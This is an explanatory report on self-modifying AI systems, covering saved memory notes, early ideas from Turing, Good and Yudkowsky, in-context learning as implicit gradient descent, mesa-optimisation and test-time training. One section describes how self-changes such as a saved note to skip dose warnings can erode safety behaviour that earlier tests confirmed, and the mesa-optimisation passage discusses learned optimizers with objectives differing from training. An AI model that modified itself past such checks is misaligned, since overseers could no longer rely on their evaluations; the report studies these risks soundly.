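# Self-modifying AI systems: how AI changes itself, and how competition could drive it

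## What it means for an AI system to change itself

Self-modification is a change that an AI system makes to itself that alters how it later behaves. The change can be as small as saving a line of text or as large as helping to design the system's replacement. Programmers of the earliest computers wrote instructions that altered other instructions, and the idea that a machine might improve itself this way is about as old. The idea became practical with large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models can write prompts, programs and training data, which make up much of an AI system.

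### How a model learns, and what happens afterwards

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model's input is a sequence of numbers representing pieces of text (tokens). The network multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers to produce a probability for each possible next token. The intermediate results, called activations, exist only while the network is processing an input. The layout of the layers is the architecture. Large models have billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand.

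Training sets them. A training program gives the network an example, measures the error in its output, and calculates for each weight whether raising or lowering it would reduce that error. Then it moves every weight slightly in the helpful direction. This is a gradient step:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope of the error)

A toy network might have a single weight that multiplies its input. If the weight is 2, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, the network outputs 4. The squared error is 4, and the slope of that error with respect to the weight is −8. With a learning rate of 0.05, one training step moves the weight from 2 to 2.4, which raises the output to 4.8 and reduces the squared error to 1.44. Training a real model repeats this process many times on an enormous amount of text, adjusting billions of weights at once.

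Developers usually then train the model further. In fine-tuning, they continue with a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, a person or a program scores the model's attempts at a task instead of supplying the right answer, and gradient steps make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse requests such as help with building a bomb, uses both methods. It changes the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned.

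After training, the developer normally freezes the weights and puts the model to use. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls such models "fundamentally static" because they cannot adapt their internal parameters to a new task. They can still respond to whatever is in the context window, the text that a model can process at one time. A few worked examples there may make the model better at a task for the rest of the conversation. This is called in-context learning, and it does not change the stored weights.

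The model is surrounded by a scaffold, an ordinary computer program that holds its prompts, tools, memory and workflow. The scaffold puts text into the model's context window, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. A model that works through many steps in this way is usually called an agent.

### A change need not be an improvement

Self-modification includes changes that don't improve the system. Self-improvement is self-modification that makes the system better at something, by some stated measure. Recursive self-improvement is self-improvement in which each improved system is better at producing the next improvement.

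Suppose a coding agent rewrites the tool it uses to search files. If the new tool crashes, the agent has modified itself but is worse off. If the new tool finds files faster, the agent has improved itself. If the faster search also helps the agent find faults in its own code that it used to miss, and fixing those helps it find more, the self-improvement is recursive.

Self-improvement may not stay recursive for long. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, pointed out that a gain in a system's overall ability may let it improve a component a second time without making a third round possible. He compared this to an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. The compiler applies a fixed set of routines and is finished once it has used up the opportunities those routines can find. A recursive process may or may not have a limit on its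 total gain, depending on the size of later gains. If the first round adds 10 points to a score and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points, however many rounds there are. If every round adds more than the one before, there is no such limit.

Another question is how much of the work a system must do for a change to count as its own. Gao and colleagues focus on who controls the learning. They class it as ordinary training when engineers choose the data and schedule the updates, even though the gradient steps may be identical to those of a self-evolving agent. An agent counts as self-evolving only if its updates come from its own experience or feedback and have a lasting effect on its behaviour, and if it can explore or start learning by itself. They treat this as a matter of degree and concede that full autonomy is still an aspiration.

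Requiring a lasting effect would rule out most in-context learning. The wider definition of self-modification includes it, with good reason, since a change that lasts for one conversation can still alter what an agent does during it, including which commands it runs.

### The parts that can change

| Part | What a change looks like | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temporary activations | Examples, or the model's own earlier reasoning, enter the context window and affect what it produces next | Until the text leaves the window |
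| Stored memory | The agent saves a note that the scaffold puts into later prompts | Until someone deletes or replaces the note |
| Scaffold code | The agent rewrites a tool, a standing instruction or its workflow | Until the next rewrite, or until someone restores the old version |
| Weights | A training program takes gradient steps on the current input, or on data that the model wrote or selected | For one input, or for good if the system saves the result |
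| Architecture and training procedure | A model designs a new network layout or writes new training code | For the life of any network that someone trains with it |
| Successor model | A model does part of the research and programming for the next one | For the successor's life, and perhaps longer through what it helps to build |

The successor model fits the definition only loosely, because the old model's weights don't change. Including it makes sense if "the system" means the product line that a developer keeps replacing, and much of the historical argument about self-improving machines is about this case.

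The table is ordered roughly from shallow changes to deep ones, but the depth of a change is a poor predictor of its consequences. For example, a saved instruction to run commands without asking first could matter far more than a small adjustment to the weights.

Gao and colleagues divide an agent up in a similar way, into the underlying model, its context (prompt and memory), its tools and its architecture. By architecture they mean the flow of control through the agent, or between several agents, which in the table falls under scaffold code. They then write a self-evolving strategy as a function:

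Π′ = f(Π, τ, r)

Here Π is the present agent system, τ is the record of what it observed and did on a task, r is the feedback it received, and Π′ is the changed system. Any part of the system can change under the formula, and Π′ may be worse than Π. A separate objective is to choose the strategy f that gives the highest total score over a series of tasks, so whoever defines the score decides what counts as improvement.

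### Four questions, and a note about dinner

We can compare cases as different as a saved note and a new model by asking what changes, who proposes the change, what acceptance test it passes, and how long it lasts. An acceptance test is the check that determines whether the system keeps a proposed change. It might be a benchmark score or a human reviewer's approval. In the Gödel machine, a theoretical design, it is a mathematical proof. Some systems have no acceptance test.

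On Monday, a user asks an assistant with a simple memory feature for a vegetarian lasagne recipe. The model answers and also calls a tool that saves the line "User is vegetarian." On Tuesday, the user opens a new conversation and asks what to cook. Before the model processes the question, the scaffold copies the saved line into the context window, and the model suggests a lentil curry.

A line in a file changed between Monday and Tuesday. The model's weights stayed exactly the same, yet it answers the same question differently. The model proposed the change, since the user never asked it to save anything. This simple design hardly has an acceptance test, because the scaffold stores whatever the model sends to the tool. The user could reject the change later by finding the line and deleting it. Otherwise, the change lasts indefinitely.

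Now suppose the lasagne was for a guest. The note is then false, and because nothing checks it, the assistant will keep leaving meat out of its suggestions until somebody notices. The assistant has modified itself without improving itself. Even a correct note about dinner would not be recursive self-improvement, because it doesn't make the next note better. A note such as "ask whether a request reflects the user's own preference before saving it" would be a small step toward recursive self-improvement.

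### Turing, Good and seed AI

In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Alan Turing (1947) described the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer then under development at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, to the London Mathematical Society. He also gave practical advice on programming, which he called making up "instruction tables". One useful trick was to have the machine construct an instruction and then obey it. For example, a program could change what it did next by adding a calculated 0 or 1 to an instruction. This simple kind of self-modification was a normal way to make a program branch.

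Towards the end, Turing addressed the objection that computers can only do what someone has instructed them to do. He asked his audience to imagine instruction tables that could modify themselves if good reason arose. After the machine had run for some time, the instructions might be unrecognisable, yet it would still be doing worthwhile calculations, perhaps the ones its makers wanted but much more efficiently. Nobody would have foreseen this progress when they put in the original instructions. He compared the machine to a pupil who had learnt much from a master and added much more by his own work, and felt that one would have to regard it as showing intelligence.

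Turing wanted a machine that could learn from experience, but he said that letting it alter its own instructions "of course does not get us very far". The main limit was memory. The planned machine would store about 200,000 binary digits, which he compared to the memory of a minnow, and he thought real progress might begin at a few million. He also expected that the people who wrote instruction tables could be replaced, since any technique that had become routine could itself go into a table. He suspected they would resist by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish".

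The statistician I. J. Good moved the argument from a machine that changes its own instructions to a machine that designs another machine. His 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. The better-known version is Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity (central paragraph reprinted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*). Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

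The word "unquestionably" is stronger than Good's argument supports. An ultraintelligent machine is by definition a better designer than any human, but the next machine might be only slightly better, and the gains might shrink from one generation to the next, as they did in the arithmetic above. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) later analyzed the limits that computation places on such a process. Good also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

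Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, combined self-change and machine design in what he called "seed AI", an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. He started with a weak machine, unlike Good, who started with one already beyond human ability. Yudkowsky expected human programmers to do nearly all the useful work at first, while the system improved small parts of itself against clear performance measures that they supplied, which amounted to an acceptance test.

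Yudkowsky also distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. Human culture improves weakly, because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge but the brains doing the work stay much the same. In strong self-improvement, whatever does the improving also gets better. He warned against using the history of culture to draw a growth curve for strong self-improvement, and he described recursive self-improvement as a consequence of already having a capable system, "not a cheap way to achieve AI".

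### Why an old safety test may not cover the new version

A model's output depends on its weights, the text the scaffold supplies and the user's request. A safety tester holds the weights and scaffold fixed, tries a selection of requests and infers from the answers how the system will handle similar ones. If the weights or the supplied text change afterwards, that inference needs a new justification.

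The toy network shows how changing a weight to improve one answer can break another. Suppose that before the gradient step a tester had checked that an input of 1 gives the correct output of 2. The step then moved the weight to 2.4 to bring the answer for a different input closer to 6, so an input of 1 now gives 2.4. The network fails a test it had passed, even though the training didn't use that input, because both answers depend on the same weight. Large networks have far more capacity to keep tasks separate, but their tasks also share weights, and training for better code can disturb a learned refusal.

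Memory can have a similar effect even when the model's weights are frozen. If an assistant saves the line "User is a nurse, skip the warnings about doses", its later answers about medicines may differ from the ones a tester saw when its memory was empty.

Acceptance tests may not catch this, because they select for what they measure, which is usually performance on a task. Gao and colleagues mention that a score might also include completion time, accuracy and robustness, in addition to feedback from the task itself. Refusing a dangerous request counts toward the score only if someone has included it. Turing's imagined machine would pass a test of useful output even if its instructions had been altered beyond recognition.

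Testing remains useful when developers change a model by hand, because they run the tests again before releasing the new version. This works when there are only a few versions and someone can hold each one back. An assistant that keeps a separate memory for each of a million users has, in effect, a million versions that change daily, and no one can run a full safety evaluation on all of them. The developer can restrict what a saved note may affect, test a sample of memories, or require a new safety check before the system keeps any change to its weights or code. Each of these measures takes time or makes the system less useful. Some changes will be harmless, and some may even make the system safer, but the results of earlier tests do not show which changes are harmful. In several cases, researchers who measured safety again after a system had adapted itself found that the system had become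 less safe.

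## In-context learning: adapting without changing any weights

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates in-context learning with translation. If a prompt contains "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", the model continues with "dog".

In-context learning is unusual because earlier parts of the input change how the model handles later parts. Giving different outputs for different inputs isn't enough to count as learning, since any program does that. After a list of French words and their English translations, "chien →" calls for "dog", but after a list of animals and the noises they make, it calls for a bark.

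### How attention uses the examples

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

An attention layer uses fixed weights to turn each token's activations into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer compares that token's query with the key of every token it can draw on. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives a high score for a good match. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The layer then averages the values, weighted by these shares, and adds the result to the token's activations.

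The weights that produce queries, keys and values stay the same for every prompt, but the attention shares depend on the prompt. In effect, the network computes a new set of temporary connections each time.

Researchers have traced some of these connections to attention heads, the attention calculations that run side by side in a layer. Induction heads match a pattern from earlier in the prompt and copy what followed it. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as "translate into English", to where the model uses it. *When Context Sticks* (2026) reports that Yin and Steinhardt compared the two across several language models and found that larger models depend mainly on function-vector heads when they learn from a few examples. Induction heads may be a step toward function-vector heads during training.

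The model could have answered "dog" by copying or by recognising a familiar task. To find out whether a transformer can learn something new from its prompt, researchers used numerical problems that were new to the model, because neither copying nor recognition would explain a correct answer.

### Small transformers that learn to fit a line

Garg and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on numbers instead of text. Each prompt used a new random linear function, which multiplies each of 20 input numbers by its own hidden coefficient and adds up the results. The prompt listed some inputs with their correct outputs and ended with a new input. Because the function changed with every prompt, the model couldn't rely on memorized answers and could only do well by working out the function from the examples.

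The model was small by current standards, with 12 layers and 9.5 million weights. The researchers trained it on 32 million different functions over 500,000 gradient steps, then froze its weights and tested it on new functions.

With 20 unknown coefficients, 20 examples are enough to determine the answer exactly. Least squares, the standard method for finding the linear function with the smallest total squared error, therefore has zero error with 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, on a scale where always answering "0" has an error of 1.

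Garg and colleagues checked whether the model was simply recalling a similar function from training. Recall can't explain its results, because even the closest of the 32 million training functions would have given an error of about 0.2. They also trained a model on only 10,000 distinct functions. That model did nearly as well as the original, even though the closest of its training functions would have given an error of about 0.5.

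The method the model had learned also worked on some prompts unlike those in training. When the example inputs all shared one pattern of plus and minus signs and the final input had another, the error with 40 examples was still only 0.004. But tripling the size of the inputs raised the error to 0.58. Least squares isn't affected by scale in this way, so the model's method resembles least squares only within a certain range.

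Transformers trained in the same way on harder problems also did well. Given 100 examples from a random decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the transformer had an error of 0.12, against 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used program for this kind of task. But Garg and colleagues had trained these models on exactly the type of problem they tested, and left open how far large language models learn this way.

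### One attention layer can compute one gradient step

These experiments measured how well the transformer learned but did not identify the calculation inside it. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the calculation is gradient descent. It showed that a single layer of linear attention, which is attention without softmax, can produce the same prediction as a model that has taken one gradient step on the examples.

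The derivation is short. Suppose a model predicts y by multiplying x by a single weight w. For a set of example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), half the summed squared error is:

L(w) = ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Its slope with respect to w is Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ. A gradient step of size η from a starting weight w₀ therefore gives:

w₁ = w₀ + η Σ (yᵢ − w₀·xᵢ)·xᵢ

To predict the output for a new input x′, the model multiplies this new weight by x′:

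w₁·x′ = w₀·x′ + η Σ (yᵢ − w₀·xᵢ)·(xᵢ·x′)

The sum on the right is linear attention. The new input x′ acts as the query and each example input xᵢ as a key, so xᵢ·x′ is the matching score. The value is yᵢ − w₀·xᵢ, the part of the example's answer that the starting weight fails to predict. With many inputs, w becomes a table of weights and xᵢ·x′ becomes the sum of products described earlier, but the argument is the same.

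Suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the starting weight is 0 and the step size is 0.1. The slope is (0 − 2)×1 + (0 − 4)×2 = −10, so one gradient step moves the weight from 0 to 1. The prediction for an input of 3 is then 1 × 3 = 3.

Linear attention gets there without calculating the new weight. The matching scores are 1×3 = 3 and 2×3 = 6, and the values are 2 and 4:

0.1 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 3

Both examples follow the rule "double the input", so the right answer is 6 and a single step gets halfway. A second layer can take another step. In the construction, each layer also updates the example tokens, subtracting from each answer the part that the step has accounted for. After the first layer, the answers 2 and 4 have become 1 and 2. The second layer adds 0.1 × (1×3 + 2×6) = 1.5, which brings the prediction to 4.5. Ordinary gradient descent (repeated gradient steps) would move the weight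 from 1 to 1.5 and also predict 4.5. The transformer has changed its working copy of the data where a training program would have changed a weight. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the error over the examples and reverse a sign along the way, which makes no difference to the result.)

A construction by hand shows only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training would find them, the researchers started a linear attention layer from random weights and trained it on regression tasks. On 10,000 new tasks, its predictions almost perfectly matched those of one gradient step. After a correction for scale, its weights also matched the hand-constructed ones, and a layer using the average of the two sets performed equally well. The trained layer and gradient descent also got worse in the same way when inputs went beyond the training range. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal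 In-Context Learner* (2023) gives a mathematical reason to expect this match, by proving that one gradient step is the best in-context learning method available to one layer of linear attention.

The match with gradient descent is looser for more realistic networks. Transformers with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and von Oswald and colleagues could match them only with a modified version of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step. A single softmax head did worse than one gradient step, though two heads came much closer. In text, a question and its answer usually sit in separate tokens, which poses another problem. In a two-layer model, the first layer learned to bring each input and its answer together, and the second took the gradient step. The researchers acknowledged that all of these were small models solving simple regression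 problems.

### The dispute over large language models

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) described in-context learning in models trained on ordinary text as implicit fine-tuning. They reported that it behaved like real fine-tuning on several language tasks.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that a transformer's ability to simulate gradient descent doesn't show that language models do so. The models in the regression studies had trained only on paired examples, while a language model trains on web pages and books. In a model with the dimensions of LLaMa-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, von Oswald's construction would need some weight tables to be more than 99.99% zeros, a far higher share than in the real model.

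Their other argument is that in-context learning is more sensitive than gradient descent to the order of examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch adds up the contributions of all the examples, so their order doesn't matter. Swapping the two pairs in the worked example still gives 3. But when Shen and colleagues shuffled eight examples in LLaMa-7B's prompt, its predictions changed noticeably, and by more than those of copies fine-tuned on the same examples in different orders. This was true even when the fine-tuning used variants of gradient descent for which order can matter. The prompted and fine-tuned models also ranked likely next words differently.

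This is good evidence against an exact match between in-context learning and ordinary fine-tuning. It's weaker evidence against a smaller learning process running inside the model, because Shen and colleagues could test only a few of the subsets of weights that such a process might involve. They acknowledged that testing every subset would take too much computation to be feasible.

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) found a problem with the evidence for implicit fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues had compared the change that examples make to a model's activations with the change that fine-tuning makes. Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison on models with random weights, which can't learn in context. On four of five datasets, these untrained models scored as high as the trained ones or higher. On a second measure, which compares attention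 patterns, the trained models did better on three of the five datasets, so some evidence for implicit fine-tuning remains.

Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that information flows differently during in-context learning and fine-tuning. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. In fine-tuning, the update to an early layer also depends on later layers. Removing that dependence from gradient descent raised the average similarity between the two processes' activation changes from 0.10 to 0.17, where 1 would mean that the changes pointed in the same direction. The researchers called the scores "still low".

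Some later work replies to these objections with evidence from psycholinguistics. People who have just read "the girl gave the boy a book" become more likely to use the same sentence structure, especially if that structure is unusual for its verb. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) found this inverse frequency effect in large language models too. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) explains that a system that learns from its errors should change more after a more surprising structure, whereas rarity should make no difference if the structure were merely still active from recent use.

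The effect suggests that something like learning takes place in the prompt, but gradient descent isn't the only method that could explain it. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) describes evidence that transformers use something closer to Newton's method, which takes the curvature of the error into account and needs far fewer steps. Probabilistic inference would also produce a bigger change after a more surprising example. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a model infers which concept from its training the examples share. Their small experimental models were sensitive to the order of examples, as LLaMa-7B is.

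If the model only has to identify a known task, the exact answers in the examples may hardly matter. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) cites an experiment in which replacing the correct labels with random ones barely affected performance, which would be surprising if the model were fitting itself to those labels. But models can do more than identify known tasks. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 could fit numerical functions from examples in a prompt, and it cites other work in which larger models followed labels that contradicted what they already knew.

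Language models probably do some of both, in proportions that depend on the task and the model. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, still describes the mechanism as an open question.

### A prompt's effect, written as a change in weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) instead asked what change to the weights would have the same effect as the prompt, whatever process the model actually uses.

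The answer comes from the way attention feeds into the next layer. Let A be the attention output for a token without the prompt, and A + δ the output with it. The feed-forward layer begins by multiplying its input by a table of weights W. Removing the prompt and adding the following patch to W leaves the result unchanged:

ΔW = (W·δ)·Aᵀ / ‖A‖²

Here Aᵀ is A written as a row, and ‖A‖² is the sum of its squared entries. For example, suppose these are single numbers, W is 2, and the prompt raises the attention output from 1 to 1.5. With the prompt, the original layer computes 2 × 1.5 = 3. The formula gives a patch of 1, which raises the weight to 3, so the patched layer computes 3 × 1 = 3 without the prompt. In a real network, the patch is a rank-1 update, which changes the layer's response to inputs along only one direction.

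In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the patched and original calculations agreed to about one part in a million. The basic result covers a simplified block and extends to stacked layers. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends it to any token in any block, and *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extends it to the designs behind models such as Gemma and Llama. Goldwaser and colleagues tested their patches on Gemma 3, Google's openly available model. One prompt asked for a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. Without the prompt, the patched model produced nearly the same probabilities for each next token as the original model with the prompt.

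A prompt does not rewrite the model's weights. Dherin and colleagues call the updates implicit, meaning that the patched calculation is "never performed on the hardware". Goldwaser and colleagues had to run the model with the full prompt before they could work out each patch.

The patch also depends on the token the model is processing. If the same prompt raises another token's attention output from 2 to 2.5, the required weight is 2.5 instead of 3. No single value of W would work for both tokens, and the researchers calculated a new patch for every token the model generated.

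The equivalence doesn't prove that any learning takes place, either, because it holds for every prompt and even for a network with random weights. Dherin and colleagues also wrote the series of patches produced as the prompt grows token by token as gradient steps, but they note that simple algebra allows this for any series of additions. Their better evidence comes from experiments with a transformer trained on regression, where the implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as real fine-tuning on the same examples and reduced the error at a similar rate.

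They then tried to make the temporary effect last. For a given prompt, they calculated the patches for up to 100 inputs and found the single patch that best approximated them all. In a one-layer model, this "thought patch" also worked reasonably well on inputs they hadn't used to make it. Saving such a patch would actually change the model's weights.

### Mesa-optimisation

Training is a search for weights that give low error. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) considers what happens if the search produces a network that runs an optimisation process of its own. It calls the training algorithm the base optimizer and the resulting network a mesa-optimizer. An ordinary image classifier is not a mesa-optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything when it labels a picture. A mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one its developers trained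 it on, so safety properties of the training process may not carry over to it.

Von Oswald and colleagues say that their trained transformers become mesa-optimizers. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) suggests that training on next-token prediction can also produce mesa-optimizers. Under this hypothesis, the network builds a temporary model of the sequence it is reading and improves that model as more tokens arrive.

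The worked example fits the definition fairly well. It has an inner objective, the squared error on the examples, which falls from 10 to 2.5 after one layer and to 0.625 after two. It also adjusts an implicit weight, which rises from 0 to 1 and then to 1.5. But each layer applies one fixed formula. The network never compares alternatives or checks whether a step has helped, and it can't take more steps than it has layers. Someone who thinks of optimisation as an open-ended search could reasonably say that the network isn't optimising.

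Even if the models in these experiments do run an inner optimization process, its objective is only to fit the examples in the prompt. The experiments give no evidence of a hidden goal that lasts from one prompt to the next. The evidence is weaker still for large language models, since researchers haven't established that they run such a process at all. A more immediate risk is that a model that fits the examples in its prompt will also fit bad examples.

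### Does this count as self-modification?

In-context learning changes how a system behaves, so whether it counts as self-modification depends on whether the system itself produces the change. When a user types the examples, the user proposes the change and the network only determines its effect, so this is self-modification in a weak sense at most.

The case for calling in-context learning self-modification is stronger when the model supplies its own examples. For instance, a model can attempt a task, receive a score and then try again with its earlier attempts and their scores in the prompt. Its own output then changes its later behaviour, which meets this report's definition of self-modification. There is no real acceptance test, because a poor attempt stays in the prompt along with its low score. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) shows that attention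 can combine past attempts in proportion to their scores, much as a basic form of reinforcement learning does, though the correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions.

The change ends when the text leaves the context window. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as "long-term memory loss", and *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) calls in-context learning "ephemeral and memoryless". The second paper also notes that learning a new task this way can't overwrite an old skill, because the weights stay fixed. In the toy network, the gradient step did overwrite one.

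In-context learning is therefore a temporary form of self-modification when the model generates the material it learns from. The change lasts only if something stores the result. A scaffold can save the text and put it into later prompts, as with the note about the vegetarian guest, but a harmful lesson can persist the same way. Some newer networks instead store what they read in weights that change while the model is in use.

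## Test-time training: weights that change while the model is in use

Test-time training means taking gradient steps on the input a model is processing while it is in use. Unlike in-context learning, it changes some of the model's weights. These changes usually last for one input or until the model finishes processing one text.

A gradient step reduces an error, and measuring that error normally requires the right answer, which a model in use doesn't have. Test-time training therefore needs a substitute for the answer that comes from the input itself.

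### Learning from a photograph without a label

Sun, Wang and colleagues solved this problem in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) by adding a second task that needs no human labels. Their network sorted pictures into categories such as "dog" and "ship", and it also had to guess whether a program had turned each picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Because the program set the angle, the correct answer is already known.

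The network is shaped like a Y. Its lower layers process the picture for both tasks, and then one branch names the object while the other guesses the angle. Ordinary training adjusts the whole network on both tasks together. When a new picture arrives in use, the program makes randomly cropped and mirrored copies of it and takes ten gradient steps, which change the shared layers to reduce the error in the guessed angle. The object branch then names the object from the changed layers' output, and the program restores the original weights before the next picture.

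Better guesses about angles help only if the same gradient step also reduces the error in naming the object. Sun and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that the method works when the gradients of the two errors point in similar directions. Their results on video frames are consistent with this. Ships have an obvious right way up, and accuracy on them rose from 66.7% with the same network kept frozen to 77.8% with test-time training. The angle is less informative for aeroplanes, and accuracy on them stayed at 70.2%. Average accuracy over seven categories rose from 42.4% to 45.2%.

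The researchers also damaged pictures in 15 ways, including noise, blur and fog. The network with test-time training made fewer errors than the frozen one on every kind of damage, and slightly fewer on undamaged pictures.

In an online version, the program takes one training step per picture and keeps the change for the next one. On many kinds of damage, this more than tripled the accuracy of a standard network, and accuracy was still rising after tens of thousands of pictures. The researchers suggested that the network benefits from forgetting features that suit clean pictures. That works if conditions stay the same or change gradually, as they did in the experiments. It might not work if they change suddenly, such as when a car with a camera drives out of fog.

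### Training on one puzzle at a time

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models solving visual puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. The solver gets two attempts, and an answer counts only if every square is right.

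The team started with the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, Meta's openly available model. They fine-tuned it on artificial puzzles of the same general kind, then ran test-time training separately for each real puzzle.

Suppose a puzzle has three example pairs, A, B and C. The program makes a practice puzzle by hiding the answer to C and keeping A and B as examples. It then does the same for A and for B. It makes more practice puzzles by reordering the examples, rotating or mirroring the grids and swapping colours, up to a limit of 250. The program has the answer to each one because it comes from a pair in the original puzzle.

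Next the program trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adds a correction to the model's frozen ones. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which makes the correction by multiplying two thin tables of numbers, so there is far less to train than in the full model. The program goes through the practice puzzles twice. The model, with its adapter, then tries to solve several rotated and mirrored versions of the real puzzle. The program reverses the rotation or mirroring in each answer, counts the answers as votes and submits the top two. For the next puzzle, it trains a new adapter from the same starting model.

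On the 400 public test puzzles, the score rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. The higher figure includes the voting, so the changed weights may not account for all of the gain. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) reports the effects of voting and test-time training separately for a method that helped win the 2023 ARCathon, an earlier competition on these puzzles. Voting over transformed copies multiplied that system's score on hidden puzzles by 2.6, and test-time training multiplied it by a further three.

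Akyürek and colleagues also raised the score of another team's model, which already used a form of test-time training, from 39.3% to 53.0%. Combined with the other team's program-writing system, the method reached about 62%, close to the human average of 60.2%. The combined system scored only 47.5% on puzzles that the organisers keep hidden. The researchers thought the hidden puzzles might differ more from the training material than the public ones did. They acknowledged that they had tuned their settings on 80 of the public puzzles and that Llama 3's original training data might have included some public puzzles.

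Tests with a smaller model show which steps mattered. With the full method, it solved 29 of those 80 puzzles. It solved 16 fewer without the rotations, flips and colour swaps, and 7 fewer when all the puzzles shared one adapter. It solved 11 fewer when trained on each pair by itself instead of on practice puzzles made from the pairs, so the adapter was doing more than storing the answers to A, B and C. Training the adapter seems to have made the model better at learning from the examples in its prompt.

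The changes didn't always help. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, average accuracy rose from 50.5% with ordinary prompting to 57.8%, but accuracy at evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. The procedure has no acceptance test to reject harmful adapters. It is also slow, taking about 12 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip for 100 ARC puzzles, or roughly seven minutes each.

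*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on that year's competition, described test-time training as a dominant approach among entries based on language models and predicted it would become the main way for such models to handle unfamiliar tasks. General-purpose reasoning models soon scored higher on the same puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues list OpenAI's o3 at 82.8% in their own comparison. ARC's creators have since released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. Researchers are still studying the method in specialised systems, as in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026).

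### A memory made of weights

Seven minutes of training per input is far too slow for reading a book. Some newer architectures make the gradient step part of the network's normal operation, so reading a token also updates weights.

The motive is the cost of attention. A transformer keeps a key and a value for every earlier token and compares each new query with all of them, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A memory of fixed size avoids this, but it has to compress what it reads. In these architectures the memory is itself a small network, and its weights W hold the compressed text. The update for each token is a gradient step:

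W_t = W_(t−1) − η∇ℓ(W_(t−1); x_t)

Here x_t is the current token, ℓ is the memory's error on it, ∇ℓ is the slope of that error and η is the step size.

Take a memory with a single weight that multiplies its input. The input is 1, the target is 2, the step size is 0.5 and the error is half the squared difference, ½(W×1 − 2)². The slope is then W − 2. Starting from W = 0, the slope is −2, and the first update gives:

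W_1 = 0 − 0.5 × (−2) = 1

If the same pair arrives again, the slope is −1:

W_2 = 1 − 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5

For an input of 1, the memory now returns 1.5 instead of 0, and its error has fallen from 2 to 0.125. An attention layer can compute the effect of a gradient step without changing any weights, but here the program overwrites the weight.

Fixed weight matrices turn each token's activations into a key and a value, as in attention. The memory learns to return the value, which is its training target, when it receives the key. To read from the memory, the network gives it a query and takes the output without updating the memory's weights.

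Such a model has two sets of weights that change at very different speeds. Ordinary training sets the slow weights, including the tables that produce keys and values, so that what the memory stores will help predict later tokens. While the model is in use, only the fast weights, which form its memory, change. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) makes the same division between a memory that changes with each text and learned parameters that shape its updates but stay fixed.

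### Fast weights

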